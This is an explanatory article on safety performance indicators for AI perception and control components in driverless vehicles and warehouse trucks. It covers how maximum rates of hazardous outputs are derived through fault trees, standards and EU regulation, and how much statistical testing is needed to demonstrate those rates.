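# Safety Performance Indicators for AI Components: Setting and Demonstrating Maximum Rates of Hazardous Outputs

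## What is a safety performance indicator for an AI component?

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that, if crossed, counts against a claim about a system's safety. Aviation has long used such indicators, and makers of driverless vehicles have adopted them more recently. Driverless vehicles depend on AI components, which are parts that learned their behaviour from data, together with the processing directly around them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by US scientific advisers, states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that engineers must rely on testing because methods of mathematical proof do not scale to large neural networks. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes BMW's approach,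 gives the example of a car that must locate any pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of 1 metre. No current perception system does that with probability 1, and enough testing will always find violations. A safety requirement on an AI component therefore has to allow some errors and limit how often they occur.

In a hypothetical warehouse, driverless trucks carry pallets along aisles that people also use. An AI function in each truck reads the cameras and laser scanners and sends a speed command to the motor ten times a second. A command is unsafe if obeying it would leave the truck unable to stop before reaching a person or an obstacle in its path. The function may issue at most one unsafe command per 10,000 operating hours, or 10^-4 per hour. All these figures are illustrative; in practice the limit would come from an analysis of how often unsafe commands lead to injury.

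An unsafe command is one kind of hazardous output, meaning an output that can lead to harm in the situation where the component gives it. The situation matters because a command to travel at two metres per second is acceptable in an empty aisle but unsafe when somebody steps out from behind a rack a metre ahead.

### The definition in UL 4600

The usual definition of an SPI comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. According to UL, the organisation behind it, the standard covers fully autonomous systems that move, such as self-driving cars and mining and agricultural machines, including their machine-learned functions. Developers following the standard produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

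UL 4600 at first described SPIs only as performance metrics related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, complained that this was loose enough for people to attach the label to almost anything. They proposed a tighter wording, which Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, quote as the standard's own: an SPI is an evidence-backed metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". For the trucks, the metric is the number of unsafe commands divided by operating hours, and it has to come from measurement, not from a calculation of what the rate ought to be. The threshold is the illustrative 10^-4 per hour, and the claim is that the speed function stays within that rate in this warehouse.

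An indicator needs all of these parts. A camera that misses 1% of the people in front of it may be good enough or dreadful, depending on what the other sensors catch. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds exposure to the definition, meaning the hours or number of occasions over which the metric is taken. People often leave this out. Three unsafe commands would be an excellent record for the trucks over a million hours, but a reason to switch them off over a hundred.

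UL 4600 does not specify the threshold for an SPI. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the creator of the safety case has to define what "safe" means. Two manufacturers could both comply with the standard while using very different thresholds. To judge whether an SPI is strict, a reader has to look at the reasoning behind its threshold.

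Most of what a company measures about its machines is not an SPI. Koopman and Kane's example of an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI) is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. In the warehouse, pallets moved per hour would be a KPI. The detection accuracy of the truck's cameras sounds related to safety, but it would also be only a KPI until it is given a threshold and tied to a claim that fails when accuracy drops below that threshold. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) likewise recommends assigning SPIs to the claims of a safety case to check whether the underlying assumptions hold.

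SPIs can also be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions between trucks and people. A leading indicator, such as the rate of unsafe commands, measures precursors to harm. Most unsafe commands would injure nobody, because the person steps back or a runtime monitor (a separate function that checks the commands and blocks unsafe ones) intervenes. Under UL 4600, a developer may not rely on lagging indicators alone, because they change only after somebody has been hurt. The link between a leading indicator and harm is an assumption, so the standard recommends comparing the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm later recorded by lagging ones.

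If an SPI's measured value violates its threshold, the safety claim is false. As Ratiu and colleagues note, the claim can also be false when the value is within the threshold. For example, a truck that cannot detect a person lying on the floor will show no problem until it encounters someone lying there. An incident also doesn't always violate the threshold. In Koopman and Kane's example, the budget is one incident per 100 million kilometres, so a single incident may be within budget, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether it is.

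### How a fixed model can have a failure rate

An old objection to failure rates for AI components is that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic. It always produces the same output for the same input, and nothing in it wears out or fails by chance, so it is unclear what a failure rate would mean. Civil aviation has long taken a similar view of ordinary software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that civil aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and call for rigorous development instead.

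The answer is that the randomness is in the inputs. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, separate the mechanism of a fault, which is systematic, from the process of failures in use, which is not. Nobody can predict which situation a truck will meet next. What one can describe, at least in principle, is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, which is the operational profile. Pai turns this into a definition. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the operational profile, and let h(x) be 1 if the model's output for x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure probability is then

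p = Σ h(x) · P(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

The sum adds up how often each input on which the model fails occurs. Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure. For a rate of hazardous outputs, h(x) is 1 only where the error is dangerous, so an input that makes a truck drive slowly past an empty doorway for no reason adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the speed function fails in only two situations: when a person is crouching behind shrink-wrapped pallets (2.0 failures per billion outputs), and when a person in dark clothes is standing against low sun at the loading door (0.7 per billion). Then p is 2.7 × 10^-9. If the warehouse moves its deliveries to late afternoon and the low-sun situation becomes ten times as common, p rises to 9.0 × 10^-9, although the model has not changed. A failure rate therefore belongs to a version of the component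 (one fixed state of it) in a particular pattern of use, and is close to meaningless without that pattern.

Nobody can write out the sum, because there are too many inputs and the developer does not know which of the untried ones would produce a failure. Strigini and Littlewood count this ignorance as another source of uncertainty, in addition to the unpredictability of the inputs. Developers can use testing to estimate the sum without knowing its terms.

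### Per output, per demand, per hour

The formula gives a probability per output, while the target is a rate per hour. The conversion is one multiplication:

rate per hour = outputs per hour × probability per output.

The speed function produces ten outputs a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the illustrative target of 10^-4 hazardous outputs per hour allows about one hazardous output in 360 million, or 2.8 × 10^-9 per output. The function with the two blind spots narrowly meets the target at first, with 0.97 × 10^-4 per hour. After the delivery times change, its rate rises to 3.2 × 10^-4 per hour, more than three times the target.

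A third unit, the demand, is often more natural than either. A demand is one occasion on which the component has to act correctly. For the truck, that is an encounter with a person or an obstacle in its path. At ten encounters an hour, the same target allows one unsafe command in 100,000 encounters.

| Unit | Number per operating hour (illustrative) | Target expressed in that unit |
|---|---|---|
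| Operating hour | 1 | 10^-4 |
| Demand (one encounter) | 10 | 10^-5 |
| Output | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10^-9 |

Published examples use both of the larger units. Werling and colleagues count failures per demand in a sample of 1,000 pedestrian encounters, in which three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. They also mention a lane-keeping system that may fail once in 1,000 hours. Denney and Pai start from one runway excursion in a million taxi operations and convert it into flight hours by multiplying by the average length of a taxi operation.

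For the choice of unit, Strigini and Littlewood advise looking for a time base on which the failure rate stays roughly constant. Calendar time is a poor one for the trucks, because a truck cannot issue an unsafe command while it is charging, and a fleet that stood idle for a month would appear to have become safer. Operating hours are better, and demands may be better still if some shifts are much more crowded than others.

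### What counts as one event

So far every unsafe output has counted as a separate event, but with real sensors, perception errors come in runs. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats this as the key technical difficulty in bounding the effect of missed detections, because a region that is hard to recognise as unsafe at one moment is likely to be just as hard to recognise at the next. If glare hides a person from the truck for two seconds, the function issues 20 unsafe outputs in a row. If this is the only failure in 10,000 hours, the function is exactly on its illustrative target when the run counts as one event, but at twenty times the target when each output counts separately.

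There is a physical reason to count runs of consecutive wrong outputs rather than single ones. A single wrong output lasts a tenth of a second, during which a loaded truck hardly changes speed, and the next output corrects it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) base a whole safety case for perception on this point in *The missing link*. In their example, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several camera frames. The sequence of misses causes the crash, so they want to limit how often such sequences occur.

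No fixed factor converts errors per frame into a frequency of dangerous sequences, because the result depends on how the errors cluster. A tester who does not know how they cluster has to count the dangerous sequences directly. Pai calculates the frequency from per-frame errors for a system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. The system looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them. If it misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 5 × 10^-5 that it fails to confirm the sign, which is within Pai's limit of 2 × 10^-4. But if the cause of the miss affects all 12 images alike, the probability is one in ten, which is 2,000 times as high. Salay and colleagues think that whether errors are independent depends on their cause. Errors due to rain may be independent from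 frame to frame, while errors due to a shiny car body persist for as long as the car is in view.

This requires a counting rule. For the trucks, all unsafe outputs within one encounter can count as one unsafe command. The 2.8 × 10^-9 then becomes the probability that a given output *begins* an unsafe command. The share of outputs that are unsafe may be higher, up to about 5.6 × 10^-8 if every run lasts two seconds (all figures illustrative). Because the rule counts a half-second run and a ten-second run equally, the safety case needs some other record of severity. The rule must also be set before the test begins, because afterwards someone can always find a good reason to count three unsafe events as one.

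### Chance, confidence and proof

Inferring the underlying rate from a count of events requires a model of how the events arise. For demands, the usual model is the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) illustrates it with the traditional urn containing balls of two colours, from which one repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Each encounter in the warehouse corresponds to a draw. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that assessors have used this model successfully on the protection software of British nuclear power plants.

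The Poisson process is the counterpart of the Bernoulli process for continuous operation. The chance of an event in any short interval is the rate times the length of the interval, whatever happened before. A truck that has run for 9,999 hours without an unsafe command is therefore as likely to produce one in its next hour as it was in its first. When trials are very frequent and failures very rare, as they are at 36,000 outputs an hour, the Poisson process closely approximates the Bernoulli process, provided the trials are independent.

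Under the Poisson model, the probability of no event in t hours at a rate λ is e^(-λt). A speed function whose true rate equals the illustrative target has an expected count of one event in 10,000 hours. The actual count will be zero in 37% of such periods, one in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%. Denney and Pai's indicator allows at most one runway excursion in a million operations. If that limit is read literally as a count, a system with a true rate of exactly one in a million would exceed it about a quarter of the time.

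Researchers still dispute whether software fits these models. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that treating software execution as a Bernoulli process is flawed. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples broke the conditions for applying the model. His reply defends the mathematics, but users must still show that the conditions hold, and in some field data they appear not to. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. They compared the scatter in the monthly counts with the scatter a Poisson model predicts, a ratio that should be about 1 if the model fits. It was 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. Once they allowed for the extra scatter, they could not distinguish a slight apparent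 improvement in Waymo's record from no change. Leaving autonomous mode is not in itself a hazardous output, but nothing suggests that hazardous outputs fit a Poisson model any better.

Completing 10,000 hours without an unsafe command would not prove that the trucks meet the target. A function exactly on the target would manage this 37% of the time, and one with twice the target rate would manage it 14% of the time. The confidence level limits the chance of passing by luck. Showing a rate "with 95% confidence" means passing a test that a system worse than the target would pass at most 5% of the time, and 10,000 hours without an unsafe command are far too few for that.

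95% confidence means that a system worse than its target would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People often take it to mean a 95% chance that the system meets its target, and Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe it as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the condition holds. But if a developer submits a hundred versions that are all worse than the target, up to five will pass on average, and none of them meets the target. To say how probable it is that a system which passed meets its target, an assessor also needs some idea of how probable that was before the test.

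Meeting a target is thus different from having been shown to meet it. Whether the speed function stays below its maximum rate is a fact about one version in one warehouse, regardless of testing. Whether its maker has shown this depends on the evidence. There is no such evidence on the first day, even if the function is excellent. Later, a mediocre function may pass its test by luck. Strigini and Littlewood say that the goals engineers set for a component must be achievable, and that it must be possible to verify *before* operation, with reasonable confidence, that the component has achieved them. In their view, certainty is never available, and how much confidence is reasonable depends on the risk a project is prepared to accept, which is higher for a racing car than for a family car.

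## How is a maximum rate of hazardous outputs assigned?

Engineers usually set a target rate from the top down. They start with how often the machine is allowed to hurt someone, list the events that could lead to that harm, and estimate how often each event would do so. They then give the AI component a share of the total, and its developers turn that share into a requirement they can check on the trained model. The warehouse trucks' limit of one unsafe command per 10,000 operating hours comes from such a calculation, in which all the figures are illustrative.

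### From injuries to unsafe commands

Suppose the warehouse operator decides that trucks failing to stop may cause at most 10^-6 serious injuries per operating hour. A fleet of 50 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year, operates for 200,000 hours a year in total. The limit then allows 0.2 serious injuries a year, or one every five years, which is harder to approve without scrutiny than the hourly rate.

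The next step is a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the machine could cause the harm. For the trucks, it would identify worn brakes, wet floors, and speed commands that are too high for the distance to a person. It would also identify sudden stops for objects that are not there, which can throw a pallet off the forks. The definition of an unsafe command does not cover these stops, so they need their own limit.

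The analysts then draw a fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their rates add up if the events are rare. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

The speed function's branch contains an AND gate, because an unsafe command does not injure anybody by itself. There has to be a person in the truck's path, not just a pallet or a rack, and the person has to fail to get away in time. Suppose that when the function issues an unsafe command, a person is in the path 10% of the time, and that in 10% of those cases nothing prevents the harm. Then

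serious injuries per hour = unsafe commands per hour × 0.1 × 0.1.

To keep injuries at or below 10^-6 per hour, the function may issue at most 10^-6 / 0.01 = 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour. For the whole fleet that comes to 20 unsafe commands a year.

Here the entire 10^-6 applies to the speed function, and brakes and floors have separate allowances. If the 10^-6 had to cover all three and the operator allocated half to the speed function, the target would be 5 × 10^-5. No formula determines the split. Pai mentions only the logic of the fault tree and "various heuristics".

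The multiplication in the AND gate needs more care than it usually gets. In its guidance for makers of driverless vehicles, the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, allows them to split a risk criterion only if the parts can fail with some statistical independence. In the warehouse, dust that hides a person from the truck's cameras may also hide the truck from the person. When the command is unsafe, the person would then fail to get away more often than 10% of the time.

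The last step is to set the requirement on the model. The target is a rate per hour, but developers training a neural network measure other things, such as how often it misses a person in a single image. To convert the target into a requirement on the model, they need to know how errors in single images combine to cause an unsafe command.

### When an assumption changes

The target is only as good as the percentages behind it. The table changes them one at a time and then together.

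| Assumption (illustrative) | Target, unsafe commands per hour |
|---|---|
| As above | 10^-4 |
| A person is in the path 30% of the time | 3.3 × 10^-5 |
| Nothing prevents the harm in 50% of cases, because staff wear ear protection | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Both of these changes | 6.7 × 10^-6 |
| Tolerable rate of harm is 10^-7 per hour | 10^-5 |

If the operator moves order pickers into the aisles and gives them ear protection, the target becomes 15 times stricter, even though the trucks are unchanged. A runtime monitor that caught more of the unsafe commands would make the target less strict. The percentages are therefore claims in the safety case and need their own indicators.

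The first percentage in the formula is the share of unsafe commands that involve a person, which is easy to confuse with the share of encounters that involve a person. If one encounter in ten is with a person and the rest are with pallets and racks, 10% is correct only if the function handles people as well as it handles pallets and racks. The speed function with the two blind spots narrowly met its target, at 0.97 × 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour, but all of those commands involved a person. The correct percentage is therefore 100%, and the function would cause 0.97 × 10^-5 serious injuries per hour, almost ten times the tolerable rate.

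A separate target for unsafe commands towards people would remove the problem. That target would be 10^-6 / 0.1 = 10^-5 per hour, and setting it would require no assumption about how the failures divide between people and pallets.

### An aircraft example in full

Pai works through every step for the system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs. Civil aviation regulators grade each possible failure by the worst effect it could credibly have, and set a permitted probability for each grade. A failure of this warning is graded minor, meaning it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, so its permitted probability is 10^-3 per flight hour. The grade is low because the pilots are looking for the signs themselves and the system only helps when they are distracted. If crews came to rely on the warning, the grade would no longer be justified.

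A fault tree divides this allowance among the hardware, the flight warning system and the learned component, whose share is 4 × 10^-4 per flight. The assessment halves that to 2 × 10^-4, assuming an average of two signs per flight and a four-hour average flight. Pai states the halved figure per taxi operation.

The geometry of taxiing determines how many images the component gets. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second, and the component has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the component to examine 12 images.

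With 6 detections needed to confirm a sign, it takes 7 misses to lose one. If p is the probability of a miss in a single image, and the images fail independently, the binomial formula gives

P(sign lost) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10^-4 when p is 0.124. Pai rounds this down and requires at most 0.1 missed detections per image. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough for a function that may lose one sign in 5,000.

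Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the images fail independently. If all 12 failed together, the rate of missed signs would be 500 times the limit, and even a much weaker correlation could exceed it. For example, if low sun hid one sign in 5,000 during the whole approach, those signs alone would use up the limit. The average miss rate per image would rise only from 0.1 to 0.1002, which a developer measuring single images would not notice.

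Pai concedes that the images come from one continuous video and are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that developers must then verify the component on real, correlated sequences. This is a fair defence, because the requirements include a limit of 2 × 10^-4 for the component as a whole, and testing that limit on real sequences would expose shared failures. But the figure of 0.1 per image has little value by itself, since a network can meet it and still exceed the component limit by a factor of 500.

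The other reason is that random failures lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, from which Pai concludes that the requirements are the tolerable worst case. This does not follow, because images that fail together, as they do when a camera faces the sun, are worse than images that fail at random.

Even if independence is assumed, the requirement depends on choices made in the analysis. An earlier analysis of the same system used a Poisson distribution and arrived at 5 detections and up to 0.19 misses per image, nearly twice as many, though Pai criticises it as weakly justified. Pai also leaves false detections to later work and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

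### Where the top-level number comes from

Pai could take the starting figure from aviation guidance, which has a table of severities with agreed probabilities. Makers of warehouse trucks and driverless cars have no such table, so they have to find a starting figure elsewhere.

Many turn to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted dangerous failure rates. One set of bands applies to functions that act continuously or often, and another applies to functions that have to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown.

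| SIL | Continuous or frequent use: dangerous failures per hour | At most one demand a year: probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |

Choosing the wrong column can make a target look much stricter than it is. The trucks' illustrative target of 10^-5 per encounter would look like SIL 4 in the right-hand column. However, the trucks meet a person or an obstacle ten times an hour, so the hourly column applies. The target is then equivalent to 10^-4 per hour, which is ten times too high even for SIL 1. A manufacturer who wanted to claim a SIL for stopping in front of people would need a stricter target or an additional protective function.

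Analysts first have to decide how much harm is tolerable, which the bands do not determine, and work out how far the safety function must reduce the risk. They can then look up the SIL, which is a standard category rather than a measurement.

Accident records offer a firmer starting point, because they show the risk people already live with. DGITM's *Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (2022), a report by the French transport directorate, calculates deaths per kilometre from police records to provide reference levels for driverless vehicles. It does not convert these figures to deaths per hour, because that would require strong assumptions about average speeds. The last two columns below rely on such assumptions and are only illustrative.

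| Type of traffic in France | Deaths per km | Assumed speed | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways, all vehicles, 2012–2018 | 1.15 × 10^-9 | 100 km/h | 1.15 × 10^-7 |
| National roads, all vehicles, 2012–2018 | 5.71 × 10^-9 | 70 km/h | 4.0 × 10^-7 |
| Urban buses and coaches outside the Paris region, 2012–2019 | 3.96 × 10^-8 | 15 km/h | 5.9 × 10^-7 |

The urban bus is 34 times as deadly as motorway traffic per kilometre, but only about five times as deadly per hour, because it travels more slowly. Neither comparison accounts for the number of passengers on a bus. The bus figure also depends on the cities chosen, and drops to 2.92 × 10^-8 per kilometre for a set of 27 urban areas plus the Paris region. The police records do not establish what caused a crash, so the benchmark does not separate accidents that a better driver would have prevented from those that no driver could have.

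EU law also contains a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10^-7 deaths per operating hour as an indicative value they could use. People sometimes quote this value with more confidence than the text supports. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

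According to the JRC guidance, the 10^-7 figure is an example taken from aggregated EU accident data, which do not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform. A manufacturer who simply adopts the figure therefore addresses only part of point 7.1.1. The figure is also more demanding for some vehicles than for others. At the speeds assumed above, it is close to the French average for motorway traffic but about one sixth of the rate for urban buses.

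The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It changed several definitions and part of the compliance assessment, and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it did not change Annex II, so the indicative 10^-7 remains. The new annex covers cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, which makes it the part of the law closest to the warehouse. It requires these cars to avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. An absolute rule works well as a pass mark for a test on a parking ramp, but it cannot replace a rate, because no perception system is perfect, and Annex II's requirements on residual risk still apply.

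Another figure may come from China. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes a planned international standard on AI safety in cars, with project leaders from China and the United States. It reports that Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute put the permitted failure rate for autonomous driving at one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then have to divide among the AI subsystems. That rate equals the trucks' illustrative target, but it applies to a whole vehicle, and Li does not define an incident. If an incident meant a death, the limit would be 1,000 times as lax as the EU's indicative figure, so he presumably means something much milder.

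Other rule-makers put less weight on numerical limits. The Japanese co-chair of a UN working group presented draft global rules for automated driving in March 2026, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website. He said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Under rules like these, the manufacturer has to propose and defend its own numerical limit.

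### Should software have a failure probability at all?

Pai's fault tree differs from normal practice in aviation, where only hardware receives a share of the permitted failure probability. For software, the severity of the possible harm determines a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must specify, review and test their work. IEC 61508 is similar. Its bands apply to a safety function as a whole, but for the software within that function, the SIL determines which development techniques to use, and using them does not establish a failure rate.

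There are good reasons for this practice. Software fails because of mistakes that developers can correct once they find them, so it seems odd to set an acceptable rate of mistakes in advance. A maximum rate is also of little use without a way to check it, and ordinary testing cannot verify the very low rates required for an aircraft's most critical functions. An unfounded probability in a fault tree could make a poor design look safe.

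Pai argues that learned components should be treated differently because of how they fail. Developers of a neural network cannot trace each line of code to a requirement, because the network learns its behaviour from examples. Even if they follow every procedure correctly, the network will get some new inputs wrong, since it generalises imperfectly. Pai therefore includes insufficient performance in the fault tree as an event with a probability, alongside random hardware failures. Pai also expects aviation regulators to ask for both a development assurance level and a numerical objective for such components, and cites proposals by the European regulator that suggest this.

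The EU regulation on driverless cars distinguishes harm caused by malfunctions from harm that occurs without any fault, for example when a working system fails to detect somebody. It requires manufacturers to keep the risk from both within reasonable limits. The JRC describes ways to estimate the risk of harm without a fault by simulation and road testing, but recommends combining the results with qualitative arguments.

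A weakness in Pai's position is that the same fault tree follows aviation practice in leaving out errors in the conventional software of the braking controller and the warning system. A bug there could suppress the warning just as a missed sign could, so the figure at the top of the tree is not the full probability of a failed warning. The definition of failure probability as a weighted sum over failing inputs also applies to any deterministic program, learned or not, and assessors of British nuclear protection systems have long used such probabilities for ordinary software. Learned components differ from conventional software in that nobody expects their failure rate to be close to zero after careful development.

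An AI component should be assigned a maximum rate of hazardous outputs, and its development should remain just as rigorous. A developer who has followed every prescribed step still cannot tell a warehouse operator how many unsafe commands to expect. Testing can estimate that rate, but the estimate will not reveal a gap in the training data that the tests did not cover.

International standards for AI in safety functions are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, describes risk factors and methods for three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to develop safety functions. The report offers only guidance, and requirements are to come in a technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from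 the German standards institute, describes Part 1 of the specification as requirements for the same three cases, for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the specification's worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### Who bears the risk

The derived maximum rate is an average, so it can hide a higher risk to some groups of people. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk also refers to an overall level. Taken literally, it would allow a driverless vehicle to be more dangerous to cyclists than a human driver is, as long as it were sufficiently safer for everyone else.

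Suppose 100 people work in the warehouse and the trucks cause 0.2 serious injuries a year, the maximum tolerable rate. If everyone faces the same risk, each person has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious injury per year. Now suppose five of them work at the loading door, where low sun blinds the cameras, and 90% of the injuries happen there. Each of the five then faces a risk of about 1 in 28 per year, while each of the others faces a risk below 1 in 4,000. The injury rate per operating hour and the rate of unsafe commands are the same in both cases (all figures illustrative).

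Defenders of an overall rate can reply that the operator is free to add other limits, for instance for each work area or for the most exposed person. The overall rate would still be necessary, because a system could distribute its risk fairly and still injure too many people. The analysis behind the overall rate can also help identify the group most at risk. The JRC notes that when manufacturers estimate residual risk scenario by scenario, approval authorities can see which scenarios contribute the most risk and ask for additional measures there.

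The reply is sound, but extra limits are hard to meet and to demonstrate, and they protect only the groups that somebody thought of. To bring the risk for the five people at the loading door down to the 1 in 500 that everyone would face if the risk were spread evenly, the operator would have to cut the injury rate there by a factor of 18. The developers would also have to demonstrate the lower rate from encounters at the loading door, which make up only a small part of the trucks' operating hours.

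## How much testing shows that the rate is met?

The simplest way to show that a component meets its target rate is to run it under realistic conditions for a set period and accept it only if it produces no hazardous outputs. The Poisson model gives the length of that period. The test has to be longer if some hazardous outputs are allowed.

### The zero-failure rule

The probability of no event in t hours at a rate λ, e^(-λt), falls as the rate rises, so of all the components that miss the target λ₀, those just above it have the best chance of passing. The tester therefore chooses a period so long that even a component exactly on the target would pass with a probability of only 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

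e^(-λ₀t) = 1 − C, which gives t = −ln(1 − C) / λ₀.

For 95% confidence, the test takes about 3 divided by the target rate, because −ln(0.05) is 3.00. For 99%, it takes 4.6 divided by the rate. The speed function in the warehouse trucks has an illustrative target of 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour, so it needs 30,000 hours without an unsafe command for 95% confidence, or 46,000 hours for 99%. The fleet of 50 trucks would complete the 30,000 hours in about eight weeks, while a pilot with five trucks would need a year and a half.

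For demands, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure per demand. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), or about −ln(1 − C) / p when p is small.

Showing that the trucks meet their target of 10^-5 per encounter at 95% confidence therefore requires 300,000 encounters. At ten encounters an hour, the test takes 30,000 hours, so expressing the target per encounter rather than per hour does not shorten it.

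| Target, per hour or per demand | Hours or demands without failure, 95% | Hours or demands without failure, 99% | Time for 50 trucks to run the hours at 95% (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 460 | half a day |
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | under a week |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 weeks |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 1.5 years |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 15 years |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 46 million | 150 years |
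| 10^-8 | 300 million | 460 million | 1,500 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood publish the same multiples for the failure rates in IEC 61508, but they do not endorse 95% or 99% as generally the right confidence level. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the test by about half, and raising it from 95% to 99.99% only triples it, whereas a target ten times as strict makes the test ten times as long. Testing alone cannot demonstrate that the targets in the lower rows are met.

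This rule is easy to confuse with an older rule of thumb, the "three times rule" described by STAT COE (2013), a US defence centre for test methods. Under the older rule, testers run a system for three times the mean time between failures they want to demonstrate, which for the trucks would also be 30,000 hours, but they allow one failure. Allowing that failure lowers the confidence to 80%, so a speed function exactly on its target would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%.

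### Permitting some failures

A single unsafe command ends the zero-failure test, although a component that comfortably meets its target will still produce one sooner or later. A tester can permit up to k events in exchange for a longer test. Its length is m / λ₀, where m is the solution of

e^(-m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 1 − C.

The left-hand side is the probability that a component exactly on the target produces k events or fewer. At 95% confidence, m is 3.00 with no permitted events, 4.74 with one, 6.30 with two and 7.75 with three. For the trucks, these values correspond to about 30,000, 47,400, 63,000 and 77,500 hours (illustrative). The component's observed rate in the test must always be lower than its target rate. Three events in 77,500 hours, for example, is a rate of 3.9 × 10^-5 per hour, less than half the permitted 10^-4.

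The tester must choose the number of permitted events before the test starts. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 hours with no events, sees one, and extends the test to 47,400 hours because one event is permitted in a test of that length. After a second event the tester extends it to 63,000 hours, and after a third to 77,500. Each of these tests would be valid if planned from the start, but together they give the component four chances to pass. A speed function exactly on its target would pass at one of the four stages about 11% of the time instead of 5%, and with no limit on the extensions it would eventually pass.

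### The exact binomial bound

When the test counts demands, the equivalent calculation uses the binomial distribution. It is usually presented as an upper bound on the failure probability, named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. After k failures in n demands, the bound is the value of p at which

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 1 − C, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

The upper confidence bound is the highest failure probability at which the test would still produce as few failures as were observed, or fewer, with probability 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. The component passes if the bound is no higher than the target. Statisticians call the method exact because the chance that the bound falls below the true failure probability never exceeds 1 − C, whatever that probability and the sample size are.

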